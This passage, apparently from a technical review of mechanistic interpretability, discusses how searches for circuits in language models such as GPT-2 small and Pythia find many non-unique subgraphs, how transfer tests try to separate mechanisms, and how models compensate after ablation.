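Searches in Pythia-160M gave a similar picture, though the IOI sheaves there averaged only 80% accuracy.

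Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the sheaves do not converge on a common core, but the IOI figures don't fully support this. Twenty random sets of 929 edges would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the sheaves did. The sheaves' shared core fell to 11 edges with the sixteenth sheaf and stayed there through the twentieth.

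Other search methods return varying circuits too. ACDC tests the attention heads within each layer in an arbitrary order, and changing that order changed the circuit. When ACDC used signals from other inputs for ablation, its IOI circuits had 353 edges on average, of which 174 appeared in every run. There seem to be fewer alternative circuits when a circuit has to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. With EdgePruning, the overlap between IOI circuits fell as low as 6% when they only had to choose the right name, but stayed at or above 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

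Some studies find much more agreement. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), three searches on different samples of examples gave circuits that overlapped by 80% to 100% in each of four models. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied analysts' choices, such as the metric and the type of ablation, and still found that the circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size. But agreement between searches doesn't show that a circuit is unique, because a method that always ranks edges the same way will keep returning the same circuit even if many others would work.

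### A sheaf with three edges

The 11 edges common to all 20 IOI sheaves reach over 90% accuracy by themselves. By testing every smaller selection from this core, Chen, Jin and colleagues found a sheaf of only three edges that chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. The edges form a single path:

input → first MLP block → head 10.7 → output.

Head 10.7 is an attention head in the eleventh layer (the numbering starts from zero). The path enters through the head's value input, which determines what the head copies but not where it attends.

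The three edges look very much like a privileged core. Average accuracy dropped to 52.3% when Chen, Jin and colleagues deleted them from their IOI sheaves, and no sheaf exceeded 80% accuracy when they excluded all three from new searches.

They still argue that no single edge is indispensable, partly because removing any one of the three left the full model's accuracy at 99.8% or more. Removing any two cut it to between 31% and 32%. This is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model tended to choose the wrong name. The path alone can't explain why removing two edges did so much more harm than removing one, since removing one already breaks the path.

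They also argue that the edges become unnecessary when they split IOI by the order of the names. They searched separately on prompts that mention the receiver first and prompts that mention the receiver second, and still found sparse sheaves that worked well with all three edges banned. But each half is an easier task than the whole, because a circuit that always picks the first name gets every receiver-first prompt right without detecting which name appears twice.

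### Whether the search finds circuits or builds them

In the intact model, head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues identified, usually lowers the right answer's score on IOI. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied the same head on ordinary text. When earlier components predict a word that is already in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. For example, it makes "love" a less likely ending to "All's fair in love and". McDougall and colleagues estimate that this accounts for 76.9% of what the head does. They also calculated the head's effect when it attends to a single word, along the same route as the three-edge sheaf. For about 85% of the vocabulary, the attended word was among the ten whose scores fell most.

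This suggests how three edges could solve IOI. The sheaf cuts the inputs that determine where the head attends, so the head should spread its attention evenly over the prompt and lower each word's score in proportion to how often the word appears. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the score for "John" falls further and "Mary" ends up with the higher score. In the intact model, the head attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers the score of the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the search turned the head into a crude word counter, which is not how the model uses it. Since all 20 sheaves contain this path, they may have more in common than their edge counts suggest.

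Optimising a mask can produce new computations because choosing edges is a kind of training. There are about 10^1,830 ways to choose 929 edges from 32,500. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) describes earlier work on "supermasks", which make networks with random weights perform a task only by choosing which connections to keep. *Break It Down* (2023), another study that trained masks to find subnetworks, therefore includes a control with randomly initialised models. If masks worked equally well on those, they would reveal little about what the trained models had learned. The same control would help show how much of a sheaf's accuracy comes from GPT-2's training.

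Zero ablation adds to the problem. Yu, Niu and colleagues defend it because averages and signals from other inputs can still carry information about the original input, which gives a circuit hidden help. They think the noisy results Wang and colleagues got with zero ablation come from weaknesses in the circuit, not the test. Zero ablation is a demanding test of whether a circuit is sufficient, but it is a poor guide to what the intact model does because it puts the network in unnatural states.

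Setting neurons to zero can make them look more informative than they are. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen3 model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values barely changed from one question to the next. Setting the neurons to zero had removed a steady signal that the model relied on, but there was no sign that this signal carried information about the particular city.

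The complements' accuracy is also hard to interpret. With either of the two IOI sheaves removed, the rest of GPT-2 small scored about 46%, close to guessing. Chen, Jin and colleagues treat this as a sign that each sheaf is complete, but one of the penalties used in the search trains the complement towards favouring neither answer.

The 46% also counts against the idea that the two sheaves are independent. Removing the 1,158-edge sheaf leaves 1,193 of the other sheaf's 1,289 edges in place, yet the network fails. If the sheaves were redundant like the inputs to an OR gate, the remaining one should have preserved the behaviour. Either some of the 96 shared edges are essential to both, or the 30,000 or so other edges interfere with a sheaf that works only in isolation. *Query Circuits* (2025) similarly takes a low complement score to mean only that the remaining edges are not a precise, self-sufficient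 combination. So the experiments show that different subgraphs can do the task alone, but not that they all do it at once in the intact model.

### Why many subgraphs can give the same answer

Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Many edges may then each contribute a little to an answer, and different sets of edges can add up to nearly the same total. For example, if 20 edges each add 1 to the right answer's lead and a lead of 5 is enough, any five edges make a working circuit. That gives 15,504 five-edge circuits, and up to four of them can have no edges in common.

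Their existence theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. Each edge adds its signal to the residual stream, and removing the edge removes that signal. The theorem ignores the normalisation steps in real transformers.
2. On the task's prompts, the final logits are approximately linear in the edges, so that each edge e makes a fixed contribution J_e(x) on prompt x.
3. The full model's top answer leads by at least γ on every prompt, and running only the circuit changes no logit by more than δ, where δ is less than γ/2.

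Suppose also that two edge sets A and B have a low overlap and that, for every prompt and logit,

|Σ J_e(x) over A − Σ J_e(x) over B| ≤ δ.

Then both circuits give the same answers as the full model. The top answer loses at most δ and its closest rival gains at most δ, which isn't enough to close a gap of γ.

The theorem takes the two matching sets as given. To argue that such sets exist, Chen, Jin and colleagues round each circuit's total contributions to a grid with spacing δ. If there are more circuits than grid cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell and so have nearly equal totals. For circuits with s edges out of E, a pair with low overlap must exist if

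C(E, s) / K > 1 + V,

where C(E, s) is the number of possible circuits, K is the largest possible number of cells, and V is an upper limit on how many circuits overlap heavily with any given one.

The counting shows only that two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, and both could be wrong. Their agreement with the full model comes from the third assumption.

The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof uses a simplified graph in which GPT-2 small has 156 edges, and so about 10^47 possible circuits. If each prompt contributes one number that can fall into any of ten ranges, 50 prompts give 10^50 cells, which is more than the number of circuits. The graph in the experiments has far more edges, which makes it easier for circuits to outnumber cells, but the theorem doesn't establish that they do in real tasks.

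Yavuz directly tested a similar additive picture, using questions that chain two facts, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from a question about the first step alone into the two-step question usually changed the answer from the final one (Paris) to the intermediate one (France). Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all.

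A few neurons were often enough to change the answer. Among the questions where the full group changed it, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. The neurons' effects were roughly additive. Such pairs of subsets were more common when the model was less confident, appearing in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer's lead was below 4 logits and in 4 of 13 where it was higher. We would expect this if many small contributions count towards a threshold, since more subsets can reach a lower threshold. But Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, and changing an answer is a different test from producing the right one.

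### Every explanation of a very small network

Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check completely. Their main example computes XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Many of these probably contain others, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit makes another working circuit.

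They then listed the ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. A circuit can have several readings because a neuron's activity is continuous, and the researcher has to decide which values count as 0 and which as 1. For example, suppose a neuron's activity equals how many of its two inputs are on. The neuron is an OR gate if activity of 1 or more counts as on, and an AND gate if only 2 does. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm required. Both algorithms fitted the network, in 159 different ways altogether.

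Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. They trained networks on single logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The counts of circuit readings are underestimates because the researchers skipped the densest circuits.

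Training one network on several gates had the opposite effect, and the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to four. Language models have far more neurons than these networks but also far more tasks, so it is unclear which effect dominates. In a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique to be useful, if it predicts what a network does or lets people control it. For those who want a single explanation, preferring the simplest circuit would not be enough, since that criterion still left more than one candidate in these experiments.

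### What can be counted

The number of circuits for a behaviour depends on researchers' choices, such as the accuracy they require, the signals they use for ablation and how much overlap they allow before treating two circuits as one. Counting only minimal circuits doesn't remove the ambiguity, because "minimal" can mean several things, which *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes. For instance, a circuit that would fail if it lost any one edge isn't necessarily the smallest circuit that works.

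The number of circuits is also a poor measure of ability. In the example with 20 edges, doubling the number of edges raises the number of five-edge circuits from 15,504 to 658,008, but the right answer's total lead only doubles, from 20 to 40. The wider networks of Méloux and colleagues gained hundreds of thousands of explanations without learning any more gates. Counting discovered circuits therefore can't determine the number of quanta in the quantization model or the number of parts k in the product p^k.

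The theories do not depend on such a count. One quantum could correspond to many subgraphs, and the product p^k needs only parts with measurable success rates, whichever edges implement them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish subgraphs from computations. They use circuits for copying rare and common words to argue that different subgraphs can implement the same computation. A forecast would then have to count computations, which requires a way to tell when two circuits perform the same one.

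## Whether several discovered circuits are several mechanisms

A model that uses one mechanism for every version of a task only has to learn it once. If it uses separate mechanisms for different versions, it has to learn each of them, and its success on one version is little evidence of how it will do on the others.

Comparing the edges of several circuits can't show whether the circuits are separate mechanisms, because repeated searches on one task return different circuits, and circuits for unrelated tasks share many components. A better check is to run a circuit found on one kind of input on another kind, and see whether it does as well as the circuit found on that second kind. Two groups used this test in 2026 and seem to disagree. Rai and colleagues found signs of several mechanisms within single tasks, while Bayat Makou and colleagues found many circuits but only one mechanism.

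### How one circuit can hide two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues began with a case in which the right answer was clear, using tasks that have little in common. One such pair is adding two numbers and entity binding, in which a model reads "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what box D contains. For each task, they built a circuit from the 5% of edges with the highest EAP-IG scores, then repeated the search on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding. The table gives the faithfulness of the three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B.

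| Examples used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit can do the other task, but the mixed circuit does both at least as well as the single-task circuits. Its high scores alone would give no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it adds equally well. Most of the addition circuit's edges are therefore unnecessary for addition, at least when the mixed circuit's other edges are present.

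Rai and colleagues found a similar result for all ten pairs of tasks they tested with EAP-IG, and for seven of nine with the cruder EAP method. In one of the two EAP exceptions, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. A search can merge two mechanisms without this being visible in the faithfulness score, but that doesn't always happen.

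### Variants of a single task

The same could happen within one task if a model handles some versions of it differently. This was the reason for the 136 comparisons between variants, of which only 43 showed transfer in both directions. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer from variant i to variant j as a failure if

f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j) > noise floor,

where f(C, D) is the faithfulness of circuit C on examples D. In other words, the variant's own circuit had to beat the imported one by more than chance. They estimated the noise floor by repeatedly resampling the test prompts, and its median was 5.6 percentage points.

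A failed transfer can therefore mean a modest loss of faithfulness, though some losses were large. In one set of prompts, Qwen2.5-7B read about eight objects in eight boxes. The circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The edge overlap between circuits fell steadily with distance, from 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring boxes to 0.41 for the first and last. That pattern could come from a blend of mechanisms whose proportions shift along the list, and it doesn't suggest a clean switch from one to another.

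The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Four involve IOI variants, including one that replaces names with labels such as "Person X", and three involve entity-binding variants. But the noise floor accounts only for chance in the choice of test prompts, not in the search itself. If a second search on the same variant produced a circuit with a similar shortfall, the failure would not be evidence for separate mechanisms.

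### Sorting the examples first

The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose, data-driven circuit discovery, sorts the examples into groups before searching for circuits. Their version works as follows.

1. Score every edge on each example separately. An ordinary search averages these scores over the whole dataset.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
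3. Compress the marks into 20 numbers per example, then use a clustering algorithm to group examples with similar numbers.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

For GPT-2 small, the method divided a mixture of IOI and sequence-copying prompts into seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. It also did fairly well on the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction. All of the IOI examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples went into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% expected from random sorting. The resulting circuits worked clearly better on one variant than the other in four of the seven pairs, and somewhat better in a fifth. Random groups produced such a split in two pairs.

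For the remaining 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. Within a task, Rai and colleagues also had to tell the algorithm how many groups to form, because the automatic rule divided the examples too finely. More seriously, sorting examples by their edges assumes that different edges indicate different mechanisms, which is the point in dispute. The researchers therefore treat each group as a hypothesis to test.

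### Rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for a case in which the edges might differ even though the task stayed the same. They gave Pythia models sequences of random words: five words, a target word, ten distractors, then the first five words again. The model had to produce the target next. The copying rule is the same whatever the words are, so the researchers varied only how common the words were in Pythia's training text. They used four frequency bands plus a control set that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples from each of these five conditions, in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

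The circuits look specialised at first. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were bigger. The share of a circuit's edges found in all five conditions fell from 74% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest, which seems to suggest that larger models develop more specialised circuits.

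To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges that the search had found for only one. They then compared the gains in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other conditions) / (gain on the edges' own condition).

A value near 0 would mean the added edges help only on the condition where the search found them, and a value of 1 would mean they help equally on all conditions. The results ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. In the largest, edges supposedly specific to one condition raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and by 73 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by about 1 point.

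The edges common to all five conditions kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. In every model above 70 million parameters, adding the edges found in three or four of the conditions closed at least 99% of the gap. This makes sense if a larger model offers more routes for the same signal and each search selects somewhat different ones. Results from repeated searches on a single band are also consistent with this explanation. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three searches, yet the circuits did as well on each other's test data as on their own.

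These scores come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the connections the search selected. Many studies use a looser rule that keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. Under that rule, the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions rose by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest. Almost any two circuits that share their main components would therefore appear to transfer under the looser rule.

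### Whether the transfer test can detect a real difference

A test that always found one mechanism would be uninformative, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task that has two. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether a small transformer should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of ten transformers learned both rules. In six of those seven, removing attention heads damaged copying but not recall, while removing MLP blocks damaged recall but not copying.

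The researchers ran their usual analysis on these six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits for different rules by only 0.21. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore distinguish two mechanisms, at least when they run through different kinds of components. Two mechanisms in a language model that share most of their parts would be much harder to distinguish.

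The test could also miss small differences. It had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues did find a statistically significant advantage of about 2 to 3 points in every model. They attribute it to their ablation method, which replaces signals with those from another prompt, because the advantage disappeared when they used zeros instead. But with zeros, the three largest models could barely do the task, which left little to measure. With average signals, the advantage in those models rose to 5 to 7 points, though it was not statistically significant, so some mild specialisation remains possible.

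The search also keeps or drops each edge for the whole prompt, so the circuits don't distinguish between word positions. Two conditions that use the same edge at different positions would look alike.

A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The models had to choose "is" or "are" for rarer and more common nouns, and transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99.

### Exchanging internal states

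Bayat Makou and colleagues added a second kind of test that doesn't depend on circuits. They copied the model's internal state at the last word of one prompt into a run on another prompt with different words, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band.

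This is weaker evidence for a single mechanism than it seems. The figures come from the layer where the exchange worked best, which in two of the models was the last layer. By then, the state may already contain the answer, and the exchange would work just as well between two quite different mechanisms that produce answers in the same format. To show that the computation is the same, researchers would have to exchange a signal from an earlier step, such as the record of where the repeated words first appeared.

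### Several mechanisms at work on one prompt

A model can also run several mechanisms on the same prompt and combine their results. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda studied this in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each component directly added to the logit of each possible answer, and traced each attention head's contribution back to the words it attended to. The model reaches "Italy" roughly as follows.

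1. At "Colosseum", early MLP blocks write many facts about the building into the residual stream. The model hasn't yet read what the sentence asks for.
2. At the final "of", subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". They do this whatever the question is. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises "basketball".
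3. Relation heads attend to "country of" and raise many countries, including Italy and Spain, with little regard for the subject.
4. Mixed heads attend to both parts of the prompt and do both jobs.
5. MLP blocks at the final "of" also raise countries in general.

Suppose the subject heads add 2 to both "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to both "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then leads with 4, although each group alone ties it with another answer.

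Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern additive, but a behaviour can still depend on several circuits jointly when their contributions to the logits add. In their toy example, a model classifies numbers by whether they are divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the "yes" score if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 when both circuits are active, so the model outputs "yes", but −0.5 when only one is active, so it outputs "no". A model that had learned just one of the circuits would output "no" for every number. It would start to output "yes" only after learning the other, even though the logits would have improved with each circuit.

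The number of mechanisms in factual recall depends partly on how they are defined. Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if it draws over ten times as much from the subject as from the relation, a relation head if the reverse holds, and a mixed head otherwise. They also saw preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, which would make the types even harder to tell apart.

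### Two accounts of arithmetic

Arithmetic seems to involve many more parts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama3-8B solves problems such as 226 − 68. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to get most answers right. Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158, and their combined effect gives it the highest score.

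Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and sorted 91% of the important neurons into types. Switching off one type lowered accuracy on the matching problems by an average of 29 points, from 95%, so the remaining types could often still produce the answer. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics accumulated gradually over training and explained most of the model's accuracy at every stage tested, as expected if the ability consists of many small additive parts.

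*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

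*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used to find these paths. The method replaces the model's MLP blocks with a more readable substitute and traces signals through it. In a smaller test model, the best substitute predicted the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts. The method corrects this mismatch for each prompt it analyses, but the corrected version can still reach the original model's output by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues therefore check the paths by intervening in the original model, and report that the effects mostly match those expected from the paths.

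Kantamneni and Tegmark, by contrast, describe addition as a single algorithm. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve that circles while moving steadily in one direction. The models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, much as one adds hours on a clock face. One of the three was GPT-J, in which Nikankin and colleagues had found a bag of heuristics.

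The choice of tool may explain part of the difference. In a later review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that the substitute components used for tracing can "shatter" a geometric structure into separate pieces. For addition, these components produce something like a lookup table, with one entry for each combination of inputs, whereas the helix analysis produces a rule. Tracing also covers only one prompt at a time, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

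The two accounts may also describe one computation at different levels of detail. A circle that repeats every ten numbers encodes the last digit, so a neuron that reads part of this circle would look like a last-digit heuristic. The linear part of the helix could supply the estimate of size. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* shows how one geometric scheme can add on several circles in parallel. To add 6 and 8 on the circle with period 5, the model adds their remainders, 1 and 3, to get 4. On the circle with period 10, it also gets 4, the remainder of 14. The positions on all the circles together identify 14. One could count this as a single mechanism or as one per circle.

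### What would tell the two readings apart

The transfer results conflict less than they appear to. The two groups agree on copying: all nine pairs of sequence-copying variants that Rai and colleagues tested transferred in both directions. Changing how common the words are doesn't change the copying rule, but asking about the eighth box instead of the first may change what the model has to track.

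The frequency-band study also suggests that the 86 one-way transfers can be explained without a second mechanism. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain this by size, since the rarer-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. Only the seven pairs that failed both ways are therefore good candidates for separate mechanisms.

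A stronger test would combine edge-level transfer with an exchange of internal signals. Researchers would extract several circuits for each condition, to see how much they vary by chance, and run each circuit on both conditions. They would then copy an intermediate signal from a prompt in one condition into a prompt in the other. In IOI, the copied signal could be the S-inhibition heads' signal about which name to avoid. If the answer changes as expected, both conditions use that step in the same way.

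| Do the circuits transfer? | Does exchanging the signal work? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both ways | Yes | One mechanism |
| One way | Yes | One mechanism, which one of the circuits captures less fully |
| Neither way | Yes | Different routes that share this step |
| Both ways | No | The same edges, carrying different signals |
| Neither way | No | Two mechanisms |

The IOI name mover is an example of the fourth row, since the same component responds to different signals depending on the order of the names.

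Researchers can't use transfer between conditions to separate mechanisms that act on the same prompt or, for the same reason, to determine whether low-overlap sheaves perform different computations. In both cases, they need to change one supposed mechanism's input while holding the other's fixed. For example, if Claude 3.5 Haiku has a separate path for last digits, copying that path's signal from 16 + 18 into 36 + 59 should change the answer from 95 to 94. If the model computed the sum in one piece, there would be no separate last-digit signal to copy.

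## What removing one circuit reveals about the others

An ablation measures one part's contribution only if the rest of the network behaves as before. But later components read the stream that the removed part wrote to, so their outputs may change too. The change in the answer then includes both the loss of the part's own contribution and the effect of those later changes.

### Separating the loss from the response

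A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the right answer's logit while everything else stays fixed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use it to measure the response:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the right answer's logit after an ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Suppose that a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later components made up for 60% of the loss. Someone who looked only at the ablation would value the head at 0.2. The result can also be negative, because removing a head may disrupt later components that depend on it.

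The formula gives the size of the response but not its cause. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes two toy networks in which removing a component x makes no difference to the output. In one, a second component outputs the negative of whatever x outputs, so the total is zero with or without x. In the other, the second component outputs nothing while x is intact and supplies the same signal as x once x is removed. Removing only x therefore can't show whether the second component cancels x or backs it up.

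### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first clear case came from the IOI circuit, where Wang and colleagues found that removing all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. They repeated their path patching on the damaged network and found eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, that now copied the right name into the output. In the intact network, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours networks that still work without them.

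McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured the direct effect of every later layer. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed more after they replaced an earlier attention layer's output. They called this compensation the Hydra effect.

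Late MLP blocks also responded. In the intact model, they lowered the score of the top answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that answer was removed. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. But when McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from weaker suppression by the MLP blocks. So even in the study that named the Hydra effect, much of the compensation came from weaker suppression rather than from new heads taking over.

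### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda extended the search to single heads, ordinary text and models of several families and sizes. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The models partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. It could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's original effect on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

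Some of the repair came from LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no other component responds,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE,

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose that the right answer's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale is therefore enough to produce nearly all the self-repair in the earlier example, without any other head or neuron doing anything different. Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of LayerNorm at roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, and treat the figure as a rough indication.

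Another part of the compensation came from small groups of neurons that opposed the head's effect, and did so less once the head was removed. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron alone made up for at least 10% of one head's effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. They also suggested that some later heads might do whatever earlier heads had left undone. In support of this, the backup name movers also move names in other kinds of text when nothing has been removed. But previous-token and induction heads did not seem to have backups.

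### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues for a single explanation, in which the components that seem to step in after an ablation were already responding to the ablated part in the intact model. The ablation changes the signal they receive, and they respond to it in the usual way.

They worked with four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false twin that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of the right answer's lead. To vary the core's signal by degrees, they defined a dose

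λ = (v − m) / (a − m),

where a is the neuron's normal activity on a statement, m is the midpoint between its activity on that statement and on the twin, and v is the value the researchers impose. Suppose that a neuron's activity is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. A dose of 1 leaves it at 6, a dose of 0 sets it to 4, which favours neither answer, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2, as if the statement were false.

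An ordinary ablation is also a dose, but the researcher doesn't choose its size. Setting this neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which pushes the model towards "false" twice as hard as the false statement would. For another pair of statements, zeroing the same neuron could be a quite different dose. This may be one reason measurements of self-repair are so noisy.

Ahmad and colleagues then held the core at each dose and measured how much a later component r contributed. They did this by swapping r's activity for its value on the twin statement, with the core dosed there too, and recording how far the right answer's lead fell. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

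E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ.

Here own_r is what r contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ_r is how strongly r responds to the core. A component r is called a relay if γ_r is positive and a counterweight if it is negative. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line on true statements was −0.33 − 0.73λ. This neuron cut the right answer's lead by 1.06 in the intact model (λ = 1) and by 0.33 with the core neutral (λ = 0). With the core reversed (λ = −1), it added 0.40 to the lead. In an ablation study, it would look like a component that had compensated for the damage to the core.

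Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. That ratio is weak evidence about networks in general, because the researchers had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variation at ½ and −½, depending on the model. A spare that switched on only below some threshold would have produced a flat stretch followed by a rise. But slightly curved lines predicted the responses at the new doses better than straight ones, so the result supports a gradual response more than an exactly linear one.

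### Seven heads in the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, using two of the three name movers (heads 9.6 and 9.9) as the core. Ten other heads from the IOI circuit are in later layers, where a change to the core can affect them. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.89 |
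| 11.2 | backup name mover | −0.13 |
| 10.2 | backup name mover | −0.08 |
| 11.6 | backup name mover | −0.06 |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.05 |
| 11.9 | backup name mover | −0.02 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | −0.02 |

Head 10.7, which suppresses words that the model is about to copy, has a slope more than twice the other six heads' slopes combined. Three heads did not follow the law. Two of them, both backup name movers, barely responded to the core. The third, the negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response because it reads the core largely through head 10.7. When the researchers also controlled head 10.7, the response became almost straight.

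"Counterweight" here can mean a head that contributes less when the core contributes more, or a head that opposes the right answer. A negative slope shows only the first, since the head's total contribution can still be positive. For instance, a head with an own contribution of 0.3 and a slope of −0.1 adds 0.2 in the intact model and 0.3 when the core is neutral, so it helps in both cases.

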